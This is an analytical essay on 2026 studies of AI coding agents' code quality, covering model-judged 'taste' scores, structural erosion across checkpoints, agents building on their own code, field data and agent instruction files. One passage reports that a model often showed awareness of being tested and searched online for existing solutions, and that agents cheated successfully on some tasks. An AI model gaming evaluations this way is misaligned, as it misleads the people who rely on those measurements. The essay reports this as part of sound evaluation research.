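Since the end of July 2026, the language models judging the last two checks have been Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and Snorkel AI averages their scores. A submission needs more than 2 out of 5 to pass, which the lead researcher, Henry Ehrenberg, compares to getting better than a D.

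### How the scores have moved

*Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026), published on 7 July, reported scores that seemed to support the critics. GPT-5.5 had the highest basic score, but only 28% of its working solutions were also tasteful, compared with 63% of Fable 5's. The table compares the July scores with those on the leaderboard in late November.

| Model | Basic, 7 July | Tasteful, 7 July | Basic, November | Tasteful, November |
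|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 50.5% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 44.2% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 53.7% | 34.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 60.0% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 61.8% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5's tasteful score nearly doubled, although its basic score fell, because the benchmark's method changed. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Snorkel AI replaced a single Claude judge with the two-model panel, ran each model three times, and counted 95 tasks instead of 88. The panel is stricter, giving scores about 4% lower on average. Claude Sonnet 5 gained almost as much as GPT-5.5, so the old judge favouring Claude's code wouldn't explain both gains. Too much changed at once to say which change caused either rise, and the July gap between GPT-5.5 and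 Fable 5 is weak evidence.

The November scores do show progress between generations. About 39% of the working solutions from Claude Opus 4.7 and about 41% of those from GPT-5.4 were also tasteful, compared with 61% for GPT-6 Astra and 64% for Opus 5.5. But Opus 4.8 had already reached 69%, so later models have gained by solving more tasks, not by writing better code when they solve them. Opus 5.5 fails 38% of the tasks on behaviour and another 22.5% only on quality, so poor taste isn't the main reason it fails.

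Two other findings suggest that models often have the ability but don't use it reliably. In July, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied with 33 tasteful solves each, but only 13 tasks were solved by all three, and 55 by at least one. Some of that variation could come from the judges. Snorkel AI also wrote a version of each task with hints that stop short of the exact solution, and agents solved all but about five of those. As with the coupling questions, knowing where to look made a large difference.

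### Who judges the judges?

In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, the software engineer and writer Luu tested the single-judge version by having a coding agent regrade the same submissions ten times with the same Claude model. The taste verdict differed from the official one 23% of the time. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the number of solutions rated tasteful fell by more than half. Ehrenberg says the panel is more consistent when it grades the same code twice, but averaging two models doesn't settle which standard is right.

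Luu also objects to the length limit. One task is to fix missing dates in Plausible, a web analytics tool. The original programmers did it by rewriting a single line. The benchmark counts that as two lines, one deleted and one added, so a solution can have at most three to count as tasteful. Opus 4.7 wrote equivalent code but spread it over four lines for readability, and failed. Fable 5 instead changed the function that produces the data, so that other code using the data wouldn't have the same problem, and also failed. Luu thinks a reviewer could fairly reject Fable 5's fix for changing too much. Somebody who cares about keeping each rule in one place might prefer it. Comparing every submission with one reference solution favours whatever the original programmers chose.

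Judges may also favour code from their own model family. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5 regraded 30 submissions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had already graded. It gave higher scores to all three companies' code, by 0.67 points for Anthropic's and 1.08 for Google's. Claude might therefore score Anthropic's code slightly too high, but 30 submissions are too few to be sure. The judge also gave one submission a perfect 10 although an automatic check had caught one service importing another's code, which is the kind of coupling a judge of design should notice. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that model judges match people's preferences on average, but that their verdicts depend on the choice of model, the task format and the wording of the prompt.

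Copying is another risk, because a copied solution would do very well in a comparison with the original. Fable 5 showed signs of knowing it was being tested in 49% of its runs, and such signs tend to accompany searches for an existing solution online. Ehrenberg responded by limiting internet access to a short list of sites and excluding tasks on which an agent had cheated successfully.

Human reviewers don't provide a fixed standard either. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without being told who wrote them. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, but accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests still weren't good enough to merge. Some of the rejected fixes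 had bugs or broke other code, while others were only badly written.

The newest models in that study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models, which gives some independent support to the ranking that Senior SWE-Bench first reported for their successors. METR doesn't treat the rejections as evidence of a limit on what models can do, because the agents had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments.

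### One rewrite from first principles

The best evidence that a model can use design principles on a large scale comes from Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026). Every is a media and software company whose document editor, Proof, kept crashing after launch. Several parts of the program, including the database, the repair code and the live document, could each change what counted as the current text. Two senior engineers each rewrote Proof's collaborative editing system, and their versions scored 89 and 96 out of 100. Every then gave models the same original code.

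Claude Fable 5 scored 91, and the previous best, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 63. GPT-5.5 scored 62.5 while following a plan by Opus 4.7, which itself scored 33.5. Most of the points are for design. Removing the old machinery and proving that the new system still works are worth the most, at 25 points each, and leaving no old or duplicate ways of changing a document is worth another 17.

Opus 4.7's score breakdown is the clearest example of a model describing a principle without applying it. It got 12.5 of 20 points for its plan but only 2 of 25 for simplifying the system, while Fable 5 got 17 and 24. Every hadn't published the original grading sheets, so it reconstructed these part-scores from its evidence to fit the published totals. Only differences as large as these therefore mean much.

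This one codebase refutes the claim that models can only talk about design, but it can't show how often a model would succeed elsewhere. The results Every reports come from one run per model, and the follow-up instructions differed between models. Fable 5, for instance, was told to check every rule in its plan against the code and tests. Fable 5's two-point lead over the lower-scoring engineer is also much smaller than the nine-point gap between the two graders of Opus 4.7, who gave it 29 and 38.

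On Senior SWE-Bench, the same model produces a tasteful solution about one time in three. Its tasks differ from Every's in many ways, but the difference in prompts bears directly on the critics' claim. In its opening prompt, Every tells the model that the code is bad and asks what a clean design would look like and which rules should hold everywhere. A Senior SWE-Bench request describes the desired behaviour and doesn't mention design. If that difference matters as much as the experiments with hints suggest, an agent asked to put the shop's cancellation rule in one place would probably do it well. An agent asked only to add the collection counter might fix the phone app's check and leave all five copies where they are.

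## What happens when agents build on their own earlier code?

An agent that adds the collection counter but leaves five copies of the cancellation rule can still pass every test, and the copies cause problems only when the code changes later. Most coding benchmarks don't measure these problems, because each task starts from code that people wrote and ends once the tests have run. In 2026, several research groups had agents continue from their own code instead.

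### Thirty-six programs that keep growing

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 hand-written programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, 196 in all. At the first checkpoint, an agent writes a small program from scratch. At each later one, it gets its own program and a description of new features to add. It doesn't get the earlier conversation, so it can learn about its past decisions only from the code.

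One of the problems asks for a tool that searches source code:

1. Search Python files for an exact piece of text or a regular expression (a compact notation for patterns in text).
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files as well.
3. Accept patterns with placeholders. For example, `print($X)` should match any call to `print` and report what stood in place of `$X`. To do this reliably, the tool has to work out the grammatical structure of the code instead of treating it as plain text.
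4. Let rules select code by its place in that structure, and replace what they match automatically.
5. Search Go, Rust and Java files.

An agent that scatters facts about Python through the first version has to rework it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. An agent that keeps everything about a language in one place mostly has to add entries there. The description specifies only the outward behaviour, such as the command that starts the tool and the format of its output, so the agent has to choose the design itself.

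The agents don't see their results on the hidden tests. At every checkpoint, these tests cover the behaviour that the description states or shows (the core tests), less obvious cases, error handling, and everything that earlier checkpoints required. Orlanski and colleagues report three solve rates. The strict rate requires all the tests to pass, the isolated rate leaves out tests from earlier checkpoints, and the core rate counts only the core tests.

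Suppose the first version of the search tool reports the wrong column whenever an accented letter comes earlier in the line. Unless the agent happens to repair the fault, the tool fails the same test at every checkpoint, and the agent's strict score for the whole problem is zero, however well the new features work.

### Structural erosion

Orlanski and colleagues noticed that agents tend to put each new feature into a function that already exists, so a few functions end up with most of the program's decisions. They call this structural erosion. To measure it, they use cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent routes through a function, which is one plus the number of decisions in it. The shop's `cancel_order` contains a single `if`, so its complexity is 2. Each function has a mass that depends on its complexity and its length:

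mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass that sits in complicated functions:

erosion = (mass of functions with complexity above 10) / (mass of all functions)

For example, a program might have three functions. One has a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, so its mass is 20 × √100 = 200. The other two have a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each, so each has a mass of 4 × √25 = 20. Only the first is above the cutoff, so the erosion is 200/240, or 0.83. If a programmer split the big function into five simple ones below the cutoff, the erosion would fall to zero.

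The cutoff is abrupt, so a function with a complexity of 10 adds nothing to the numerator, while one with a complexity of 11 adds its whole mass. Orlanski and colleagues reached the same conclusions with cutoffs of 8 and 12 and with other weights for length.

Their other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. Neither measure captures everything that makes a program hard to change. The shop with five separate cancellation checks could have zero erosion because all its functions are short and simple. A search for duplicates could also miss the phone app's copy.

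### What fifteen models did

The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a prompt that asked them only to solve the problem. No model passed every test at every checkpoint of even one problem. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict rate, at 14.8% (29 of 196 checkpoints). Those 29 checkpoints came from 18 problems, an average of fewer than two each. Its isolated rate was 28.1% and its core rate 66.8%, so it usually got the main behaviour right but missed some details.

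The highest core rate was 67.3%. Orlanski and colleagues attribute it to Claude Opus 4.5 in their text, but their results table lists it under Opus 4.6 and shows 57.7% for Opus 4.5.

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, a command-line tool for managing shared resources, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, its complexity rose from 13 to 92, and its mass under the formula rose from about 80 to about 1,425. The first version used a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth checkpoint, Opus had replaced the library with a handwritten loop, with a pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

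To see whether people's code does the same, the researchers sampled up to 30 past versions of each of 473 Python projects on GitHub.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

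The last two rows are based on fewer human projects than the others. The 53% is 103 of 196 projects, and the 68% is 256 of 378. Human code also grows more verbose in most projects, so the clearer difference between agent and human code is how much more verbose it becomes.

Even that comparison is loose, because the steps are not equivalent. Each agent step adds one feature to a young program, while each human step covers the changes between two sampled versions, which might be a one-line fix or a year of work. Many of the human projects are also large libraries that took years to write, whereas the agents wrote small tools in consecutive sessions.

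An appendix contains the paper's strongest evidence against the concern it raises, that eroded code makes the next change harder. If it did, erosion at one checkpoint should predict failure at the next, but the correlation between the two was −0.018, close to zero. Erosion predicted the cost of the next checkpoint slightly better, with a correlation of 0.167. The number of lines in the program predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. The agents' code became more tangled and later checkpoints became more expensive, but these results don't establish that the tangling caused the failures.

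### Newer models and the same strict rate

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page has a leaderboard that includes models released since the paper. The table shows a selection, with reasoning effort in brackets.

| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (extra high) | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 | $3.84 |
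| Claude Fable 5.1 (extra high) | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium) | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (extra high) | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra (medium) | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra (extra high) | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |

GPT-6 Astra has the best strict rate, but it solved only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5 (32 versus 29), a difference that could easily be chance. Over the same generations, models improved a great deal on METR's tasks and noticeably on Senior SWE-Bench.

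One possible explanation is that models have got better at single tasks but not at building on their own earlier decisions. Another is that the strict rate is close to a ceiling that has little to do with design. The agents cannot ask questions or see test results, so if a few hidden tests depend on a detail that the description leaves open, every model will eventually fail them, and the failure will recur in the regression tests until the end of the problem. Orlanski and colleagues revised ambiguous tests and judged every problem solvable in principle. Still, the strict rate barely moves while the core rate rises by several points, so it probably does not measure design alone.

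At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra now has a verbosity of 0.16, below the human projects' average of 0.19, though its erosion is still well above theirs. However, the leaderboard gives the share of lines that match a wasteful pattern as 0.83 for the same run. By definition, verbosity can't be lower than that share, so one of the two columns must use a different unit or definition.

### Asking for better code

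Orlanski and colleagues also tested two prompts meant to make the agents write better code. One listed habits to avoid, such as oversized functions, heavy nesting, long chains of `if` and `else`, and needless checks. The other told the agent to plan, write the simple solution, make sure it was correct and then tidy it up.

| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, bad habits listed | Erosion, plan first | Strict rate, plain prompt | Strict rate, bad habits listed | Strict rate, plan first |
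|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |

In the abstract, the researchers report that erosion and verbosity improved by up to a third. Their table shows a larger effect on erosion, which the list of bad habits cut by 34% to 57%, and elsewhere they report a cut of up to 62.3% at the start of a problem. They give the average loss in the strict rate as 2.3 points in one place, but the figures in their table average 2.4 points for the list and 3.6 for planning. Both prompts raised the average cost of a checkpoint by about 12%.

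The code started out better but usually still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. GPT-5.4 with the list of bad habits was the only exception.

The GPT-5.5 results don't fit well with the idea that erosion explains the failures. With the list, its code had an erosion of 0.21, well below the human average, but it solved 18 checkpoints, compared with 29 without it. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the loss may be chance. But if complicated functions were holding the agent back, cutting them by more than half should have helped at the later checkpoints. The extra instructions may have distracted the agent from correctness, or short functions may not make a design easy to extend.

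### Human code or agent code as a starting point

To isolate the effect of inherited code, researchers have to give one agent the same task on two versions of a program. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, published a way to do this in June, which they call CodeThread. They applied it to 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro among them:

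1. They emptied the functions that matter for the task, keeping only the names and inputs.
2. An agent wrote the missing code from a description.
3. They kept the result only if it passed the project's existing tests and hadn't already solved the task by accident.
4. The agent then attempted the real task twice, once on top of its own code and once on top of the original programmers' code.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent solved fewer tasks when building on its own code than on human code, and in three it solved more. The largest gap was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7, which solved 45.2% of SWE-bench Pro tasks from human code and 32.0% from its own. GPT-5 lost 12.5 points on FeatBench, a set of new features, but that is only two of 16 tasks. The average loss was smallest for bug fixes,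 at 4 points, and largest for refactoring, at 8.

In 454 cases, the agent succeeded from only one of the two starting points, and in 64% of those it was the human code. Patel and colleagues found that differences in cyclomatic complexity, nesting and length did not predict which starting point led to success. The clearest predictor was a difference in how the agent's code and the human code checked input or handled errors. When they differed in this way, the odds that only the human code led to success were 1.83 times as high.

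In the shop, for example, suppose the original `refund` raises an error when an order has no payment, and the agent's version does nothing. No test refunds an unpaid order directly, so both versions pass. Later, somebody asks for a message that tells customers why they can't have a refund. The new code shows the message when `refund` raises an error, so with the agent's version customers never see it.

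This explains only part of the gap. The researchers asked a language model to trace the failures, and it linked about a fifth of them to such a change. About three-quarters remain unexplained. The comparison may also favour the human code a little, because the original programmers wrote the task and its tests with their own version in front of them, and the models may have seen that version in training.

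### Three changes in a row

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026), Pan, Zhang and colleagues distinguished two ways an agent's earlier work could do harm. The code might be badly organised, which is what people usually mean by technical debt, or it might be wrong, so that the next task starts from a broken program.

The SWE-Maintain benchmark has 100 sequences of three real code changes from 50 Python projects. An agent makes each of the two later changes twice, starting once from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own, and the same hidden tests check both attempts. The researchers first replayed the developers' changes to make sure that later ones didn't break the tests for earlier ones, except where the developers had changed behaviour on purpose. They tested five coding systems, each with GPT-5.6 Luna and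 DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own changes, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. The average gap was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. At the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the runs that went on to build on their own changes did 1.8 points better, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the loss. When the earlier tests had to pass too, the gap grew to 14.0 points.

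The researchers then split the pairs by the state of the agent's own earlier code. In this table, an agent succeeds only if it solves the new task and all the earlier tests pass.

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Already fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
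| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| Passes them, and the new task isn't already done | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

The entire loss came from runs that started from broken code. Agents almost never repaired an inherited failure, unsurprisingly, since nobody had told them about it and the tests were hidden. The failures also interfered with new work. Agents starting from broken code solved the new task, judged by itself, 7.6 percentage points less often than agents starting from the developers' code.

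One of the projects reads patches, which are files that list changes to code. The agent had to add a function that accepts a patch as a string, but its function dropped the line endings when splitting the string into lines, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the program accept strings. The agent found its own function, copied the method and failed again. When it started from the developers' version instead, the same agent solved the second task.

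Pan and colleagues found no detectable disadvantage to building on agents' code rather than people's once the inherited code passed all the earlier tests. The estimated difference was +2.7 points, with an uncertainty range of −0.5 to +6.1, so a loss of more than half a point is unlikely. Neither the size nor the complexity of an agent's earlier change predicted whether it would hinder the next one. This is the best evidence so far against the idea that agents' working code is a worse foundation than people's.

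This evidence, however, comes from conditions in which bad design has little time to cause problems. The median project has 1,744 lines of Python, and the median change touches one file and 17 lines. In every run, most of the code was still the developers' own, and a poor decision could affect at most two later changes. In Fowler's example of technical debt, cleaning up the code saved more time than it took only after three new features. The shop's five copies of the cancellation rule would also look harmless if the next two requests concerned e-mails.

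One of Pan and colleagues' cases fits the usual idea of technical debt well. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which had removed some names that the library used. The developer defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. By the third change, the file contained other code that used the old names, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. Only the developer's version led to success in 36 cases like this one, while only the agent's version did in 53 others.

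CodeThread and SWE-Maintain seem to disagree. Both required the agent's code to pass the existing tests, but only CodeThread found a loss. Its tasks were often larger, averaging more than five files to edit on SWE-bench Pro, where most of the large gaps appeared. It also used older models. In CodeThread, the agent always had to rewrite code that the next task depended on, whereas 55 of the 200 later changes in SWE-Maintain were functionally unrelated to the earlier ones. A small loss in large projects and none in small ones would fit both sets of results, but nobody has run the two methods on the same projects.

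In SlopCodeBench, an agent's mistakes stay in the program and count against it at every later checkpoint, so the strict rate would fall even if the code were perfectly designed. Teams can catch many of these mistakes by rerunning their old tests, but the agents in these experiments couldn't because the researchers had hidden the tests.

### Code quality in real projects

*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, October 2026) examines 50 long-lived open-source projects, half in Java and half in Python, each with at least 1,000 recorded changes and some trace of coding agents. The researchers used SonarQube, a program that inspects code for known problems, to compare each project in 2021, before ChatGPT, with the same project in 2024 and 2026.

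Code quality stayed largely stable. In 2026, the projects had significantly fewer "code smells" (patterns that suggest maintenance problems) per function and less estimated work to fix them. Complexity, bugs and security problems showed no consistent change. The projects didn't grow faster, though the Java projects recorded somewhat more activity.

These averages cover the whole codebase, most of which is old. The researchers counted about a million functions in the 2021 versions and only about 90,000 new ones between 2024 and 2026, so new functions make up roughly 8% of the total. If they had 50% more problems than the old ones, the project's average would rise by about 4%. The study also has no comparison group of projects without agents, so it can't separate the effect of agents from that of other changes in those years.

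Other field studies have found harm. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), a study of the instruction files that teams write for agents, summarises two of them. In the first, open-source projects produced code much faster after adopting Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. The speed gain faded, but a 30% rise in warnings from code-checking programs and a 41% rise in code complexity persisted. The second, of autonomous agents, found about 18% more warnings and 39% higher complexity. Patel and colleagues also cite large analyses of GitHub that found more duplication and more rewriting of recent code as AI assistants spread.

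Conclusions about code quality depend on how researchers measure it. Marchezan and colleagues count problems per function, so a project that doubles in size and in warnings looks unchanged, although a team that has to deal with those warnings might consider it worse. Whether agents' code lasts also depends on how researchers measure it, according to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code: How Measurement Choices Decide the Verdict* (2026).

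Results for agents as a group can also hide large differences between them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers 37,623 proposed changes, about 33,600 of them from five commercial agents and the rest from people working on the same projects. The researchers followed the accepted changes for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from the people.

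### More code, about the same amount of software

If agents' code were as good as people's and much faster to write, companies should be finishing more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tested this with records of 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared firms that had just adopted AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way.

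After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and proposed 23% more changes. But the firms didn't complete significantly more tasks or projects. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished work, and the tasks didn't become larger on average.

Chen and Stratton trace the difference to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. According to the French news report *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, review times rose by 49% and requests for revisions nearly doubled. The agents' code might be worse, but reviewers might also trust it less or need longer to understand it when no colleague can explain it. Monperrus would say that the firms should let agents review the code.

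Quartz (2026) describes a similar pattern in a study of more than 100,000 developers by researchers at MIT and Wharton. With the latest tools, developers produced 741% more lines of code but released only 20% more software. Some of the extra lines may be padding.

### Why the laboratory and the field differ

In SlopCodeBench, an agent works alone from an empty folder. In a mature project, it adds to a structure that people designed, existing tests run after every change, and a colleague can reject its work. The 50 projects in Marchezan's sample all had at least two main contributors and an automated process for building or testing the code. Developers also choose which tasks to give an agent, and presumably do the ones it tends to get wrong themselves. We therefore expect the code in these projects to be better than what the same agents write unsupervised.

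That makes stable quality in the field compatible with steady decline in the laboratory. Some of the harm from poor code also won't appear in the finished program. If a reviewer notices that an agent has written a sixth copy of the shop's cancellation rule and sends the change back, SonarQube will never analyse the copy, but Chen and Stratton's data will include one more revision and a longer wait.

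## Can judgement about software be trained, or written down as rules?

A reviewer who rejects a model's code because it adds a sixth copy of the cancellation rule is giving a lesson in design, but the rejection doesn't change the model's weights. Models learn mostly from scores that a program can calculate. People who blame models' failures on poor execution and people who blame them on missing judgement therefore agree that models improve fastest on verifiable tasks, which a program can check quickly. They disagree about whether judgement would improve as fast if somebody found a way to score it.

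### What a score from tests teaches

Suppose a developer trains a model on the request "let the support desk cancel orders". In its simplest form, one round of reinforcement learning goes like this:

1. The model attempts the request eight times. The attempts differ because the software picks each token partly at random.
2. A program runs hidden tests on each attempt and scores it 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.
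3. The training software subtracts the average score of the eight from each attempt's score.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make attempts above the average more likely and attempts below it less likely, in proportion to the difference.

Suppose that, of eight attempts, four give the support desk its own check, two use the shared table of permitted moves, and two leave out the refund and fail. Subtracting the average score of 6/8, or 0.75, gives each working attempt +0.25 and each failing one −0.75. The model learns to include the refund, but it can't learn from the score that the table is better, because both designs get +0.25. The copied check gets twice as much reinforcement in total because the model wrote it twice as often. Once all eight attempts pass, every score equals the average, so the adjustments are zero and the model learns nothing more from the task.

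The copied check causes trouble only when the shop opens its collection counter, perhaps a year later. A training task would have to include later changes to the same code to capture that problem. Pan and colleagues took their sequences of three changes from the histories of real projects, and a developer could build training tasks the same way.

Their results suggest that training on a score from the accumulated tests would strongly discourage regressions, because agents almost never recovered from their own broken code. They also suggest that design would hardly affect the score, because agents did about as well starting from their own working code as from the developers'. Agents tended to do better from their own code when their earlier changes had touched the functions that the next task needed, so a score on the next task would partly reward an agent for happening to have worked in the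 right place.

Even a real benefit from good design would be hard to detect this way. If the shared table raised an agent's chance of handling a later request from 50% to 55%, it would take about 1,600 attempts from each version to tell the two apart by usual statistical standards. By contrast, a single run of the right test would reveal a forgotten refund. Training can combine weak signals from many tasks, but the agent has to do the later work for each task too.

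### Scoring quality directly

Developers could instead score the code itself. Ouyang and colleagues did this with static checking, but static checking can reward only qualities that someone has defined precisely.

Some design decisions are precise enough to check automatically. The shop could add a check that fails if any file other than the one holding the table sets an order's status. All five copies set the status themselves, so the check would catch every one, including the phone app's, whose condition looks different. Training on this check would favour the shared table, but it would also favour a helper function in the same file that sets any status for any caller without consulting the table, which defeats the check's purpose. Prompts against oversized functions had a similar limit in SlopCodeBench. They lowered the starting level of erosion but usually didn't stop its growth.

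A model could grade qualities of code that a fixed check can't, but its scores would be noisy, as Luu found when one judge regraded the same code. Training on those scores would also reinforce whatever the judge scores highly, including short code that resembles the reference solution.

People's judgement is a better standard, but it costs more. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a forum post, proposes a way to make it cheaper:

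- Before starting an ordinary job, an engineer saves a copy of the code and a rough specification.
- After the job, a model turns the material into a precise specification and a list of conditions for a model judge.
- The engineer checks the judge, or grades an agent's attempt directly. This is quick because the engineer has just done the same work.

The post proposes this as a way to measure agents, arguing that test sets like METR's include too few tasks that are hard to grade and may therefore overestimate what agents can do on long jobs. The same records could also be used for training, but engineers would produce them only as fast as they finish their own jobs, while a program can score millions of test results.

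### Tasks without a quick answer

If the explanation from scoring is right, models should lag on work whose quality takes a long time to judge or has no agreed definition. The November 2026 update from METR, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America's account of a report in MIT Technology Review, the staff considered none of them useful, a judgement that could cover both near misses and hopeless attempts. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

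METR (2026) had seen a similar split in June, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) is older but closer to everyday programming. It tested agents from early 2025 on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but that, in METR's judgement, the projects couldn't easily use, because of gaps in the tests, formatting problems or generally poor quality. METR's researchers had read every request and were confident that none depended on private knowledge, since the projects' developers discuss their work in public. Missing information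 therefore doesn't explain the poor quality, as it would for an agent that had never heard of the collection counter. The sample is small, though, and newer models write much better code.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on a broader mix of tasks that the research group Epoch AI needed done for its own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

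Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They object that most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, on which progress has been rapid. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected all the papers leading agents produced. They expect models to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with newer ones.

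One round of rejections is evidence of a gap, but showing that the gap is growing would take at least two measurements of open-ended work. The closest we have for software is Senior SWE-Bench, where the share of working solutions that were also tasteful rose up to Claude Opus 4.8 and hasn't risen since. METR's time horizons kept doubling every few months over the same generations of models. The two scales aren't comparable, so we can't say how much the gap has widened.

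The cause is also less certain than the agreement about it suggests. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a forum post, looked for properties that explain why agents are much stronger on some tasks than on others. It tested several explanations on METR's records of agents at work and found little or no support for any of them, which its author attributes mostly to limits in the method and the data. A program can grade every task in METR's original set, so comparing those tasks can't reveal much about how checkability affects agents' performance.

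### Instructions in a file

Teams can write rules for a coding agent without waiting for better training. Many now keep them in a project file that the agent reads when it starts work. The file might include a rule such as "never use magic numbers" (unexplained constants in the code) or the steps for changing the database. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) reviews earlier research on these files. One group sorted the contents of 2,303 of them into 16 categories. Others found that the files vary in how fully they explain a project's testing, and studied what they leave out about how the software has changed over time.

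*A Few Pages of Markdown* links such files to a smaller loss of code quality. The researchers used 441 private projects at 27 companies to build a four-level scale of how much AI configuration a project contains. They then applied the scale to separate open-source projects that had started using coding agents. An earlier study had matched those projects with similar ones that hadn't adopted agents, and measured how much more each outcome rose in the adopters. The table shows these extra rises for projects whose first AI coding tool was an agent.

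| Outcome after adopting agents | No AI configuration in the project | Some AI configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Code complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings from code-checking programs | +24% | +14% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15% | +14% |
| Commits (saved changes) per month | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added per month | +48% | +69% |

Complexity rose about half as much in projects with instructions, even though their output of new lines rose more. But given the reported standard errors, the rise in complexity could plausibly be from 21% to 92% without instructions and from 9% to 47% with them. If we treat the two estimates as independent, they differ by about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily happen by chance.

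Even if the gap is real, the files may not have caused it. Projects with instructions were more popular and more active, with a median of 174 stars (bookmarks by users) and 389 proposed changes, compared with 55 and 87 for the others. Busy projects with many contributors probably review changes more strictly, which would limit complexity with or without an instruction file. Comparing changes over time removes steady differences between projects, but not differences in how well they cope with a lot of agent-written code. Teams that write instructions may also use better models.

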